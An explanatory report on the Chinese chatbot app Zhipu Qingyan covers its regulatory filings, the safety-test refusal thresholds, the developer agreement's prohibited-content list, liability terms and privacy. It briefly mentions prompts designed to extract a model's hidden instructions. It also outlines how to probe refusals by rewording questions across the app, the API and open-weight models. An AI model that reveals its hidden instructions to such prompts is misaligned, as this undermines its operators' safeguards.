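# The Zhipu Qingyan (ChatGLM) App: User Agreement, Content Rules and Privacy Policy

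## How Zhipu Qingyan was cleared for public release

Zhipu Qingyan (智谱清言) is a chatbot app from Zhipu, an AI company in Beijing. It answers questions, holds long conversations, and writes prose and code. Zhipu launched it on 31 August 2023, through app stores and as a plug-in for the messaging service WeChat, according to TechNode's *Chinese tech firm Zhipu AI launches generative AI assistant Zhipu Qingyan* (2023). The first version ran on ChatGLM2, one of Zhipu's language models. China's rules for generative AI had come into force sixteen days before the launch, and the app opened on the day the first group of chatbots received permission to serve the public.

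Zhipu's sustainability report says the company began in 2019 and grew out of a computer science laboratory at Tsinghua University. Its names can make it hard to match an app to a legal entity. It offered shares in Hong Kong as Knowledge Atlas Technology, then changed its English name to Z.AI Co., Ltd. The HKEX notice *Change of Company English Name* (2026) set 17 July 2026 as the date for the new short name "Z.AI" and left the Chinese short name unchanged.

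The app seems to have kept its name. The app directory MWM lists it as 智谱清言, but the listing is undated, so it is weak evidence of the current name. Zhipu told investors before the share offering that it serves users through its own mobile apps and websites. This suggests that the Beijing company operates the app, but confirming it would require checking the operator's name in the current app agreement.

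### The documents a user accepts

A user agreement (the "app agreement") and a privacy policy govern use of the app. Zhipu has told investors that it provides such documents to users. Searches of the public web found neither, but Zhipu may still have published them.

Some related documents are easier to find. The closest is Zhipu's developer-platform agreement, *大模型开放平台用户协议* (2024), in the version effective 3 June 2024. Beijing Zhipu Huazhang Technology (北京智谱华章科技有限公司) issued it for people who use Zhipu's models through an API, which lets one program call another. The overseas service, Z.ai, has separate *Terms of Use* (2026), last updated on 14 April 2026, and a *Privacy Policy* (2025), last updated on 29 September 2025. A Singapore company, Jingsheng Hengxing Technology Pte. Ltd., issued both.

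None of these is the contract that a user of the Chinese app accepts. The developer-platform agreement is decent evidence of how Zhipu drafts its contracts, and the same Chinese law applies to both services, so some overlap is likely, but this doesn't prove that a particular clause appears in the app agreement. The Z.ai documents are less relevant because they have a different issuer and cover a different market.

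### Why the law requires a contract

The Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services (the "Interim Measures") took effect on 15 August 2023. China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), issued them jointly with six other government bodies. Under Article 2 of the official text, *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (CAC, 2023), they apply to services that use generative AI to provide text, images, audio, video or other content to the public in China.

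The same article excludes companies, universities and other bodies that develop or use the technology without offering it to that public. Three lawyers at Han Kun, 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), trace this exclusion in *平衡与发展* to public comments on the April 2023 draft. They expected it to lighten the burden on model research and reassure businesses that wanted chatbots for internal work. Zhipu therefore needed no clearance under the Interim Measures to build ChatGLM2 in the laboratory, but it did need clearance to put a chatbot based on the model in an app store.

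Article 9 of the Interim Measures makes the provider legally responsible as a producer of online content. It also requires the provider to sign a service agreement with registered users that sets out the rights and duties of both sides. Zhipu would presumably have written a user agreement anyway, as nearly every app company does. Article 9 does not dictate the wording, so a company can meet this duty and still write terms that favour itself. Article 4 lists the banned content.

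### Security assessment, algorithm filing and service filing

Under Article 17, providers of services with "public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" must also carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms. This stock phrase in Chinese internet law refers to services that could shape public opinion or move people to act together. The phrase is broad, and in practice regulators have applied it to chatbots open to the public.

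Companies had reason to take this seriously, because on 31 July 2023 a leading app store operator announced that it was removing nearly 100 apps that offered ChatGPT-related services. Two other Han Kun lawyers, 解 and 赵 (2023), report in *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* that the operator cited missing permits in its notice. The permits were required under the older rules on "deep synthesis", the Chinese legal term for AI-generated media. The lawyers published their analysis three days before Zhipu's launch and said it drew on limited practical experience.

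In 2023 the general procedure for security assessments came from a 2018 regulation on online services of this kind, under which a provider assesses itself or hires an outside body to do so. The assessment covers, among other things, who is responsible for safety, how the service verifies users' identities, what logs it keeps, and how it deals with illegal content and complaints. The provider then submits an unpublished report to the cyberspace authorities and the police, who can question the provider or inspect the service.

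An algorithm filing concerns the method behind a service. It rests on a regulation about recommendation algorithms in force since March 2022, which the Interim Measures extended to generative AI. The Guangzhou Industry and Information Technology Bureau's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a local government guide for companies, lists four papers to submit:

- a signed commitment
- an account of how the company meets its responsibility for algorithm safety
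- a self-assessment report on the algorithm
- the text proposed for publication

This filing is due within ten working days after the service begins, so it can legally follow a launch. *Deciphering the AIGC Compliance Blueprint (Part II)*, by the law firm Zhong Lun, describes the filing's purpose as algorithmic transparency, although the public gets only the short published text, not the self-assessment.

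The CAC runs the system and publishes the lists. TechNode's *China's Cyberspace Administration launches register for AI services* (2023) reports that a list released in June 2023 covered 41 companies. The article mentions ByteDance, Alibaba and Baidu, among others, but not Zhipu. Zhipu told investors that it completed 14 algorithm filings between June 2023 and November 2025, so its first dates from the same month as that list, about two months or more before the app opened.

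When people say that China has "approved" a chatbot, they usually mean that it has completed the service filing. Article 17 does not set out this filing as a separate procedure, but the Guangzhou guide gives the article as its legal basis. According to the guide, the application goes to the provincial cyberspace office, which passes it up to the national CAC, and the CAC publishes a number for each service that succeeds. In practice, the filing works as permission to open to the public, although the Chinese word for it, 备案, means placing something on record and sounds like a formality.

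DataGuidance's *China* (2024) reports that since 2 April 2024 the CAC has published these filings in a list that gives the model name, filing entity, territory and registration number. According to a notice about Beijing's filings carried by Zhitong Finance (2025), apps already on the market should also show the name and filing number of their model in a prominent place or on the product's details page. Zhipu's own number and filing date therefore have to come from the CAC list, where the company should appear under Beijing, or from the app itself, and the two should match.

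A lighter procedure, called registration (登记), applies to services that call another company's filed model through an API. The filing guide for companies by 崔 and 范, *生成式人工智能服务合规备案指南*, treats filing and registration as distinct compliance routes. If Zhipu's filing number appears in another company's app, it identifies the underlying model but does not show whether that company has registered its own service.

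### The first batch, and whether it had eight members or eleven

Zhipu was in the first group to pass, along with Baidu and SenseTime, according to TechNode's *China now has over 180 LLMs approved for general use* (2024). Accounts of the group's size differ. Jiemian News' *China approves 11 LLMs under new AI Regulations* counted eleven models. A note from the broker Zheshang Securities, relayed in Yicai Global's *Zheshang Securities* (2023), counted eight companies whose models had passed on 31 August and said that services from 360, iFlytek and Alibaba would also open.

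The difference between the counts of eight and eleven remains unexplained, though it does not affect Zhipu's place in the batch. The three others in the broker's note would make up the difference, but the note says only that they would open, not that they had passed, and Jiemian's short report does not name any of them. The two sources may also have been counting different things, since one refers to companies and the other to models.

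Being in the first batch meant more in 2023 than it does now. TechNode reported more than 180 approved models as of August 2024. The CAC had recorded 346 filed services by 31 March 2025, according to China Daily's *346 generative AI services filed with Cyberspace Administration of China* (2025), and Beijing alone had 209 by the end of that year, Zhitong Finance reported. Zhipu told investors that it had completed eight service filings between August 2023 and June 2025. The timing of the first is consistent with the app's launch, but the total does not show which filing covers which product.

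### The tests in the Basic Safety Requirements

On 29 February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee published fairly exact requirements for a chatbot to pass assessment, in technical document TC260-003, usually called the Basic Safety Requirements. Zhipu Qingyan had opened six months earlier, so the document's thresholds cannot show what Zhipu had to achieve in August 2023. They are a guide to later assessments, which may include some of Zhipu's other seven filings.

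The 2024 document sets tests for both the training data and the finished model. People check a random sample of at least 4,000 training items and must find at least 96% of them acceptable. Software then checks at least a tenth of the data, using keywords or a classifier (a program that sorts text into categories), and at least 98% of that sample must pass.

For the model, the company has to build three banks of test questions and draw from them at random.

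| What the test measures | Minimum size of the bank | Minimum number drawn | Result needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are safe | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% acceptable |
| Whether the model refuses what it should | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Whether it answers what it should | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

The 90% threshold applies separately to manual, keyword and classifier checks. Questions in the last bank in the table have to cover subjects such as China's political system, history, ethnic groups and national heroes, along with personal matters such as gender and health, so a company cannot pass by having its chatbot refuse all political questions.

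For example, a hypothetical chatbot passes the first test if testers draw 1,000 questions and find 930 of its answers (93%) acceptable under each kind of check. It passes the second by refusing 288 of the 300 questions it should refuse (96%). But if it also refuses 21 of the 300 questions it should answer (7%), it fails, because the limit is 15 refusals.

Suppose the developer loosens the filter so that the chatbot refuses only 12 of those ordinary questions, but correct refusals of forbidden questions also drop from 288 to 282, or 94%. The chatbot fails again, this time because it refuses fewer than the required 285 forbidden questions. A good part of the engineering work is meeting both limits at once.

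The first threshold is fairly lenient, because a model can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass, and the company knows the question bank because it built it. The version now in force is a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025, so the figures for a new filing should come from that text. All eight service filings that Zhipu reported to investors came before that date.

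### What a filing proves

A service filing is good evidence only that a named company submitted a named model and that the CAC allowed its public release. Anyone can check this against the list. Zhipu also reported to investors that it had received no penalties or formal warnings under China's AI rules in the period its prospectus covered, and its Chinese legal advisers confirmed its view that it had broken none of those rules in any material respect. Zhipu has an interest in saying this, but a company can be liable for statements in its prospectus.

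The filing is much weaker evidence about the chatbot's quality. The CAC's list does not include test scores, so a reader cannot tell a model that barely passed from one that passed easily. The filing also does not show that the app agreement is fair, or that Zhipu handles data as it promises in its privacy policy.

The filing also applies to a particular model. Zhipu Qingyan launched with ChatGLM2, and Zhipu has since released GLM-4, GLM-4.5 and GLM-4.6, among others. Article 17 requires providers to update their algorithm filings when the details change, but users cannot tell from an August 2023 entry which model the app uses today. To find out, they can start with the model name and filing number that the app displays.

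## How to tell whether a request or an answer is prohibited

Clause III.3 of Zhipu's developer-platform agreement lists 20 kinds of content that users must not produce on the platform. The agreement binds developers, so it can't be used to settle a dispute about the app. But about half of the list repeats Chinese regulations on online content, which apply to Zhipu Qingyan regardless of its own agreement.

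A user breaks the clause by sending prohibited content to the platform or by "inducing" (诱导) the platform to return it. Someone who pastes in a defamatory article breaks it even if the model refuses to work on the article. The wording doesn't obviously cover a user who asks an innocent question and gets a prohibited answer. If a student asks for a summary of a battle and the model adds an ethnic slur, it would be odd to say the student induced it.

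### The 20 items

The agreement gives the items as a flat list with no definitions or examples. Sorted by subject, they look like this:

| Subject | Prohibited content | Items |
|---|---|---|
| State and political order | Opposing the basic principles of the constitution; endangering national security, leaking state secrets, subverting state power or undermining national unity; harming the nation's honour and interests | 3 |
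| Ethnicity, region and religion | Inciting ethnic hatred or discrimination; inciting regional hatred or discrimination; undermining state religious policy or promoting cults and "feudal superstition" | 3 |
| Public order and rumour | Spreading rumours and disturbing social order; inciting illegal assemblies, associations or demonstrations; acting in the name of an illegal civil organisation | 3 |
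| Sex, violence and crime | Obscenity, pornography, gambling, violence, murder, terror or incitement to crime; violent threats and "human flesh searches" | 2 |
| Other people's rights | Insult and defamation; other people's private or personal information; breaches of privacy, reputation, likeness or intellectual property; secret photos and recordings; other people's works that might cause a copyright dispute; content that might infringe prior rights | 6 |
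| Minors | Infringing minors' lawful rights or harming their physical or mental health | 1 |
| General | Breaching the "seven bottom lines"; anything else the law prohibits | 2 |

"Feudal superstition" is an official term for practices such as fortune-telling. A "human flesh search" is a crowd's hunt for someone's identity and private details, which English speakers call doxxing. "Prior rights" are rights that someone else already holds, such as an earlier trademark.

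This list dates from June 2024, and Zhipu may have changed it since. *智谱AI开放文档*, a later index of Zhipu's developer documents, links to a user agreement and a separate page on content safety. Developers should check those pages before relying on the list's exact wording.

### Which items repeat the law

Eight of the items match, word for word, Article 15 of the State Council's 2000 regulation on internet information services. These are the three items on the state and those on ethnic hatred, religion, rumour, obscenity and insult. The items on illegal assemblies and illegal organisations repeat 2005 rules on online news. So half of the list is wording that officials wrote for websites and news services in 2005 or earlier.

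Article 4 of the Interim Measures, the newer source, applies to people who use generative AI as well as to companies that provide it. It requires both to uphold "core socialist values". It also bans content that incites subversion of state power or the overthrow of the socialist system, endangers national security and interests, damages the country's image, or incites separatism. The same paragraph covers terrorism, extremism, ethnic hatred, violence, pornography, and false and harmful information. Another paragraph protects other people's likeness, reputation, honour, privacy and personal information.

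The two lists largely overlap, but Zhipu didn't simply copy Article 4. For example, its 20 items don't mention extremism by name, though the item on anything else the law prohibits would still cover extremist content.

Some items go further than the law. Article 4 prohibits infringing other people's rights in their personal information, while the agreement bans content that "involves" (涉及) such information. Read literally, this would cover a friend's phone number even if the friend had agreed to share it. China's Personal Information Protection Law, by contrast, allows companies to handle personal data with consent and exempts individuals who handle data for personal or family affairs.

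The copyright item is also broad because it covers any work by someone else that "might" lead to a dispute. A user who pastes in a newspaper article for translation could be in breach even if no one has complained.

Zhipu bans regional hatred, listing it alongside subversion and terror. This is stricter than the rules on online content in force since March 2020, which class regional discrimination as "undesirable" rather than illegal material. Under those rules, publishers should guard against and resist undesirable material.

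### The seven bottom lines and the catch-all

The item on the "seven bottom lines" (七条底线) forbids content that breaches any of these:

- laws and regulations
- the socialist system
- the national interest
- citizens' lawful rights and interests
- public order
- morality
- the truthfulness of information

The phrase comes from an August 2013 forum in Beijing, where the state internet office and well-known internet personalities agreed on the seven lines as a standard for online behaviour. A year later, rules on messaging services required users to promise to observe the seven lines when they registered. This probably explains why a slogan about online conduct appears in a contract for software developers.

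The seven lines don't help much in judging a particular request. Most of them restate other items in vaguer terms. The last is the most awkward, because Article 4 bans false information that is also harmful, whereas this line seems to ban any untrue information. Taken literally, it would prohibit a request for a short story. It would also prohibit many of the model's ordinary mistakes, even though Zhipu declines elsewhere in the agreement to guarantee that output is true or accurate. A more sensible reading is that it bans presenting false information as true, but the text doesn't say this.

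The last item on the list is a catch-all that bans content prohibited by "relevant laws, administrative regulations, etc." (相关法律、行政法规等). The "etc." extends the ban to rules that rank below administrative regulations, which include the Interim Measures and many other Chinese internet rules. This item adds no new kind of prohibited content, but it makes a breach of those rules a breach of contract too. A request can therefore pass the first 19 items and still be prohibited. Another clause names eleven laws and regulations that users must follow, from the Criminal Law to the Interim Measures.

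### Four requests

None of the 20 items bans medical content, so a summary of a medical leaflet isn't prohibited on that ground. The copyright item could apply in theory because the manufacturer wrote the leaflet, but a summary for the reader's own use is unlikely to cause a dispute.

The limits in the next clause, III.4, are harder to apply. The clause bars using the platform in services that require professional qualifications, such as medical services, and for "any decision-making" (任何决策行为). A patient who wants to understand a leaflet isn't providing a medical service, so the summary looks permissible. If the patient then asks whether to take the tablets with another drug and acts on the answer, that is a decision. Read literally, though, "any decision-making" would also cover choosing what to have for lunch. The agreement doesn't define the limit, although it states that output is not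 advice.

**A mocking poem about a named neighbour** most closely matches the item on insult and defamation, followed by those on reputation and personal information. If the poem falsely accuses the neighbour of theft, the request is prohibited. If it includes the neighbour's address and encourages people to turn up there, the item on threats and human flesh searches also applies.

It is less clear whether gentle teasing is prohibited. China's Civil Code defines reputation as how society regards a person, so a poem that nobody else reads can hardly damage it. A birthday poem about the neighbour's terrible singing is probably fine in practice, but the agreement doesn't guarantee this, because it doesn't define "insult" and has no exception for private use.

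**Pasting in a colleague's CV** is, on a literal reading, the clearest breach of the four, because a CV consists almost entirely of someone else's personal information. The colleague's permission doesn't change this, because the agreement mentions permission only in the item on secret photos and recordings.

However, clause III.11 only advises users to avoid entering personal information unless they need to do so to use the service and fully understand the risks. That advice is hard to reconcile with an outright ban. The literal reading also conflicts with Zhipu AI's list of developer tools, which includes an assistant that matches CVs to jobs. It would make little sense to offer that tool and prohibit every CV. The safest course is to get the colleague's consent and remove the name and contact details. Using the answer to decide whether to hire the colleague raises the decision-making problem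 again.

A user might ask, "Was the one-child policy a mistake?" No item bans criticism of a policy, and Article 41 of China's constitution gives citizens the right to criticise state bodies. A developer could also point out that the Basic Safety Requirements penalise a model for refusing too many ordinary questions about China's political system.

The uncertainty comes from the ban on harming "the nation's honour and interests" and from the bottom lines on the socialist system and the national interest. The agreement defines none of these terms. They would be hard to apply to a plain question about whether a policy worked, but Zhipu could easily apply them to a question that attacks the political system. Some requests are easier to classify. The item on assemblies covers a leaflet urging people to join an illegal demonstration, and the item on rumours covers an invented death toll written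 for posting online.

### How the Z.ai terms differ

The Z.ai terms of April 2026 have their own list of 13 prohibited activities, which leaves out the constitution, the socialist system, cults, illegal assemblies and the seven bottom lines. It does prohibit harming the national interests of "any country or jurisdiction", which is at least as vague as the Chinese wording and covers far more countries.

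The Chinese platform bars users from undermining the state's religious policy, while Z.ai bars them from undermining freedom of religion. A request to criticise the state's restrictions on a church could therefore breach the Chinese platform's rule but would be unlikely to breach Z.ai's.

The Z.ai terms are stricter in other respects. They ban encouraging or giving instructions for suicide and self-harm, which the 20 items don't mention, and they extend the ban on sexual content to "suggestive" material. A separate clause prohibits content for political campaigns.

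These terms treat two of the four requests differently. The CV is easier to allow, because users may provide someone else's personal information with "proper authorization". The poem is harder to allow, because the terms prohibit "disrespectful" conduct towards any third party and a mocking poem is disrespectful almost by definition.

The outcome changes less for the other two requests. Z.ai users must not treat the service as a substitute for professional medical care, but asking for a plain summary of a leaflet doesn't do that. Whether the policy question is allowed again depends on a vague phrase about national interests, although asking for the answer as campaign material would break the campaign rule.

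### What a refusal shows

A refusal from the chatbot is weak evidence that the request broke the rules, because a refusal can have several causes. In its sustainability report for 2025, Zhipu says it gives more weight to mainstream media in its training data to strengthen "positive" values. The people who label its data follow rules that fit core socialist values. Once a service is running, Zhipu reviews content before release, using automatic checks for everything and human checks for selected material. It also uses a blocklist of more than 500,000 sensitive words and a mechanism for refusing to answer.

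This is the company's description of its own systems, and it doesn't give error rates or name the app. The blocklist's 500,000 entries average 25,000 for each of the agreement's 20 items, so the filter must work at a much finer level than the written rules. A simple word filter can't tell a historian's question from a call to riot if both contain the same blocked phrase. Zhipu also updates the list over time, so a question that fails in March may work in June without a change to any contract.

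The source of a refusal also depends on how someone reaches the model:

- **The app.** Zhipu controls the model and any filters around it. A user sees only the final result and usually can't tell which part of the system stopped the answer.
- **The API.** Developers can add filters of their own, and the developer-platform agreement makes them responsible for managing what their products generate. Zhipu's moderation tool checks text, images, audio and video for sexual, violent or illegal content, and reports the type of risk and the passage concerned. A refusal in another company's app may therefore come from that company's settings.
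- **Open-weight models.** These are models that people can download and run on their own computers, where Zhipu's server filters don't apply. A refusal here most likely comes from training, unless whoever runs the model has added a filter. The licence that Zhipu AI issued for one such model, glm-4-9b, has much shorter limits on use, which concern national security, the public interest and other people's rights.

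Anyone investigating a refusal can put the same question to all three, several times each, along with a harmless question of the same form. If the app refuses the one-child question ten times out of ten and a downloaded GLM model answers it every time, a filter around the app is a reasonable explanation. A difference between the two models could also explain the result, so the comparison works best when the versions match. If the app answers a reworded question with the same meaning, a blocked word becomes the more likely cause.

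Getting an answer doesn't mean the request was allowed, either. Zhipu warns in the developer-platform agreement that its automatic filter lets some flawed or upsetting output through. A defamatory poem that the filter misses is still prohibited.

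## What users must do, and what follows a breach

Users register for Zhipu's developer platform with a mobile phone number. The platform's agreement requires them to have the right to use that number and to register as either an individual or a business. These terms resemble those of any consumer service, so they are probably a better guide to the app than the API clauses.

The number also identifies the user, because Chinese phone companies register numbers under real names. China's deep synthesis rules require providers to verify users' real identities, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

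The user must then keep these details accurate. If the registered number stops working and Zhipu reaches the user another way, the user has three working days to supply a new one, after which Zhipu may close the account. The user may not share the account with anyone, even a spouse, without Zhipu's agreement. If the user gives the password away or a fraudster obtains it, Zhipu accepts no liability and leaves the user to pursue the culprit.

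Users under 18 may use only the free features, for study or research, and only with a guardian's consent. Another clause voids the agreement from the start if someone without full legal capacity registers "improperly" (不当), and most people under 18 lack full capacity in Chinese law. Presumably a guardian's consent makes the registration proper, but Zhipu doesn't explain how a guardian gives it. Besides consent, the law requires providers to take effective measures to keep minors from becoming dependent on the service, and to publish its intended users and uses (Article 10 of the Interim Measures).

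### Banned uses

Clause III.4 has 14 items on what people do with the platform rather than what they write on it. Some are relevant to anyone with an account. Consumers can ask a chatbot for malicious code as easily as programmers can. They can also paste in a prompt designed to make the model reveal its hidden instructions, which probably counts as trying to extract data. The ban on logging in through unofficial software is relevant too, since a user might install a modified copy of the app to get around a usage limit.

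Other items are plainly meant for developers, since few consumers will decompile the software, copy the data that passes between client and server, or forge instructions while the program runs. The bans on licensed services and on "any decision-making" also make more sense for developers. They would stop a company from building a legal-advice bot on Zhipu's API, or a lender from letting the model approve loans by itself.

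Zhipu forbids users to build competing models, which is common in the industry. It also forbids them to use the platform's output to train or fine-tune any other model, except when they combine Zhipu's models with their own business use. A student who trains a small spam filter on a few hundred of the chatbot's answers would be in breach, even though the filter doesn't compete with GLM.

The list ends with two catch-all items, which ban anything Zhipu hasn't expressly authorised and any use that might harm its interests. Read literally, the second could cover someone who posts screenshots of the chatbot's mistakes. Chinese law gives users some protection. Xinmin Weekly (2020) reported in an article on China's Civil Code that when a standard term has two possible meanings, courts choose the one less favourable to the company that wrote it.

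### Labels on AI output

Users of the developer platform must not delete, alter or hide the labels that Zhipu puts on AI output. The Labelling Measures, which four government bodies issued in March 2025, distinguish visible labels from hidden ones. Visible labels are words, sounds or graphics that people can notice, such as a line at the end of a text or a mark on a picture. Hidden labels are stored in a file's metadata and record that AI generated the content, which provider supplied it and the item's reference number.

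Article 10 bans "malicious" (恶意) removal, alteration, forgery or concealment of these labels. Zhipu's clause has no such qualifier, so someone who crops the mark off a picture to use it as phone wallpaper would break the agreement, but probably not Article 10's ban. Article 10 also requires anyone who publishes AI-generated content on an online platform, including such a picture, to declare it and use the platform's labelling tool.

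Article 8 of the Labelling Measures also requires the provider to explain in its user agreement how it labels content and what the labels look like, and to prompt users to read the rules carefully. Article 9 lets a provider supply output without a visible label to a user who asks for it, but only after the agreement sets out the user's duty to label and responsibility for the content. The provider must then keep logs, including who received the output, for at least six months. The user must still add a visible label before publishing.

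The June 2024 text of the developer-platform agreement does not describe labelling methods or styles, so it would fall short of Article 8 if Zhipu still used it unchanged. Another Chinese company, which runs a supercomputing platform, added labelling rules to its user agreement on 8 September 2025, a week after the Labelling Measures took effect. If the Zhipu Qingyan app agreement has no passage on how labels look, it is either out of date or deficient.

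In February 2026, regulators took strict action over false information spread without AI labels, according to a monthly bulletin from the law firm Merits & Tree.

### Do the rules on human-like chatbots apply?

The CAC's rules on human-like chatbots have been in force since 15 July 2026. The CAC published a draft on 27 December 2025 and issued the final version with four other government bodies on 10 April 2026.

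Whether the rules apply to Zhipu Qingyan depends on the feature. Article 2 of the final rules, in a full Japanese translation by the law firm City-Yuwa, requires *sustained* emotional interaction and excludes knowledge Q&A, work assistants and study tools that don't involve it. The draft was broader. It applied to any product that simulated human personality and interacted emotionally with people, which could have covered a fairly ordinary chatbot with a friendly manner. Under the final rules, using the app to summarise a report is not covered, but talking every night to a character playing a devoted girlfriend very likely is.

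This may matter for Zhipu, since its developer terms provide for users who create "virtual characters" with its products. The companies behind Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao, three of the largest Chinese chatbots, responded to the rules by announcing that they were suspending the chatbots' agent features, according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). It is unclear what Zhipu did with its own app. The scope of the rules may also change. Legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) argue in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* that the definitions still need work.

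For any feature within the rules, a clause on guardians' consent like the one in the developer-platform agreement wouldn't be enough. The provider must:

- require users to give their age and other necessary details, such as a guardian or emergency contact
- refuse virtual partners and virtual relatives to everyone under 18, whatever their parents think
- get a parent's or guardian's consent before offering other companion features to a child under 14
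- remind users about the time after every two hours of continuous use

If no other law sets a penalty, refusing to correct a breach, or committing a serious one, carries a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. The fine can reach 200,000 yuan if the breach harms someone's life or health.

### One breach from detection to court

If a user asks for a news report of a factory fire in a real town, with an invented death toll of 40, and plans to post it as true, this breaches the agreement's ban on rumours and is probably also illegal.

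Zhipu may detect a breach through a filter or a complaint. It also reserves the right to inspect registration data and how people use the service. If it suspects a problem, it may ask the user to explain, and may block or delete if the user doesn't give a reasonable answer within a reasonable time. Zhipu doesn't define "reasonable", so users can't tell whether they have a day or a month to reply.

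Zhipu may **delete or block** content without notice if it has reason to believe the content is fraudulent, malicious or false. Article 14 of the Interim Measures requires a provider that discovers illegal content to promptly stop generating it, stop transmitting it and remove it. The provider must also fix the problem, for example by retraining the model.

The contract is most likely to mislead users about reports to the authorities. Under clause III.3, Zhipu *may* report what the user posted, but under Article 14 a provider *must* report illegal content and any users it finds using the service for illegal activities. Zhipu can choose whether to report content that breaks its own rules but no law. A user who reads only the contract would think it had the same choice about illegal content.

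Zhipu may **suspend** or end the service if a court judgment or an official penalty confirms that the user broke the law, or if Zhipu has "sufficient factual basis" (足够事实依据) to conclude this. Article 14 lists four measures against users who act illegally: warnings, restricted functions, suspension and termination. Neither Article 14 nor the agreement requires a provider to try the mildest first, so Zhipu could close the account over the fake fire without a warning.

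The agreement lets Zhipu **close an account** on seven grounds, including false registration details, illegal posts and repeated serious breaches. The seventh is any other situation in which Zhipu thinks it should end the service. Zhipu agrees to notify the user, and it may close any later account the same person opens under someone else's name.

The user can object by sending evidence. This is weak protection, because the clause has no deadline for a decision, no independent reviewer and no promise to restore an account that Zhipu closed by mistake. In a separate clause, Zhipu promises to reply to users' reports of problems within the legal time limit.

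Article 15 of the Interim Measures is stricter, requiring providers to set up an easy way to complain, publish their procedure and response times, and report the outcome. But it covers complaints and reports from the public, and it's doubtful whether these include appeals against a closed account. The rules on human-like chatbots list user appeals separately from public complaints, which suggests the drafters saw a difference. A user who can't resolve the problem with the provider can complain to the authorities under Article 18, but only if the complaint is that the service itself breaks the rules.

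The last stage is court. The two sides must first try to negotiate, and then either can sue in Beijing, where Zhipu is located. Users agree that courts may serve legal papers by text message to the registered number, and that sending the message counts as delivery. A user who changed numbers without updating the account could be sued without knowing it.

Regulatory pressure on providers helps explain Zhipu's broad powers. In the first stage of a 2026 campaign against misuse of AI, regulators dealt with more than 14,000 AI products and removed over six million illegal items, according to Merits & Tree's July bulletin. Under Article 21 of the Interim Measures, they can also suspend a provider's service for serious breaches. A company under this pressure will tend to delete content before hearing objections.

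### Would the liability clauses survive in court?

Zhipu provides the developer platform "as is" and excludes liability for all direct and indirect damage, unless the law or an express written statement provides otherwise. Users agree to protect Zhipu and its staff from lawsuits over their use of the platform, and to deal with any copyright problems caused by the output. Zhipu gives refunds only if special terms apply or the failure is solely its fault.

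Two articles of China's Civil Code largely determine whether such terms bind the user. Article 496 requires the company to set fair terms and draw attention to the ones that matter most to the user. If the company doesn't point out such a term and the user fails to notice or understand it, the user can argue that it never became part of the contract. Article 497 makes some terms void even if the company pointed them out, including unreasonable exclusions of its liability and terms that take away the user's main rights.

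Zhipu has a decent case that it gave users proper notice. The agreement opens with an instruction to read the exclusions and the dispute clause with particular care, and important passages are in bold and underlined type. Exclusions also aren't automatically void. The legal information site Delilegal points out that if they were, the warning required by Article 496 would be pointless.

The company's legal position is strongest on wrong answers. In June 2025 a user asked a chatbot about university admissions and got details of a campus that didn't exist. When the user objected, the chatbot's replies repeated the claim and promised 100,000 yuan if it was wrong. The user sued, and the Hangzhou Internet Court dismissed the claim. CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026) dates the ruling to December 2025. Ivy Liang, of the law firm Gowling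 WLG, dates the dismissal to January 2026 and adds that neither side appealed.

*Can you sue AI for lying?* (Li, 2026) reports that the court treated the chatbot's output as a service, not a product, so the user couldn't rely on product liability and had to show fault. The court found none, because the provider had used the industry's usual methods for improving accuracy and had warned users about errors. The ruling helps Zhipu only to the extent that Zhipu does the same. A provider that skipped those methods and relied on its disclaimer would be in a much weaker position.

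The blanket exclusion is harder to defend. The Shenzhen Administration for Market Regulation considers it void for a gym to disclaim all responsibility when members misuse its equipment, because the gym must still provide a safe service and proper warnings. The same reasoning applies fairly well to a chatbot. Zhipu's clause makes an exception for liability that the law imposes, which may save it, but an ordinary user can't tell what the exclusion still covers.

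I would expect the refund clause to fare worst in a consumer case.

The same regulator objects to training companies that refund nothing after 60 days, whether or not the customer has taken the classes, unless the company can prove what it has reasonably spent. If a user pays Zhipu for a year and the service fails after a month, partly through Zhipu's fault and partly through a network operator's, then on a literal reading Zhipu keeps the money for the other eleven months because it isn't solely to blame. Its best argument would be that it had already paid for computing capacity, and it would need figures to support that.

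The agreement can't stop an artist from suing Zhipu for copyright infringement, because the artist never signed it. In February 2024 the Guangzhou Internet Court found that an AI platform had infringed copyright by generating pictures of the Japanese superhero Ultraman for users who typed the name, as Ma, Xu and Wu (2026) report in *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026*. They also find that courts don't hold platforms directly liable when users upload the material, write the prompts and publish the result. It seems fair for Zhipu to pass the cost of a lawsuit on to a user who uploads someone else's drawings, but much less fair if the user typed one word and the model generated the picture.

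Having to sue in a Beijing court is inconvenient for someone in Yunnan with a claim for a few hundred yuan. Han Shiyuan (2017), a law professor at Tsinghua University, argued that under the earlier Contract Law, a standard dispute clause was void if it effectively deprived the other side of a remedy. Users can still sue under Zhipu's clause, so it probably passes that test unless suing in Beijing would cost so much more than the claim is worth that no sensible person would try.

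## How to check what happens to users' data and content

The quickest way to find the app's current privacy policy is through the link labelled "privacy policy and terms of use" (隐私政策和使用条款) in its App Store listing. The membership and automatic-payment agreements linked beside it are also worth reading for subscribers. The listing is good evidence of who is responsible for the data, since it names the seller as Beijing Knowledge Atlas Technology Joint Stock Company Limited, which appears to be the English name of Zhipu's Beijing company.

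The main legal standard is Article 11 of the Interim Measures. A provider must protect what users type and the records of their use. It must not collect unnecessary personal information, unlawfully keep input or records that could identify a user, or unlawfully pass them to anyone else. It must also deal promptly with requests to see, copy, correct, add to or delete personal information. Because Article 11 prohibits keeping and sharing this data only when done "unlawfully" (非法), the actual limits mostly come from other laws, especially the Personal Information Protection Law.

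### What the app collects, and why

Zhipu has declared only one type of data to Apple, "identifiers", such as a user ID or a device's advertising number. Apple lists these both as data not linked to the user's identity and as data that may be used to track the user. Apple defines tracking as combining the data with other companies' data for advertising, or giving it to a data broker.

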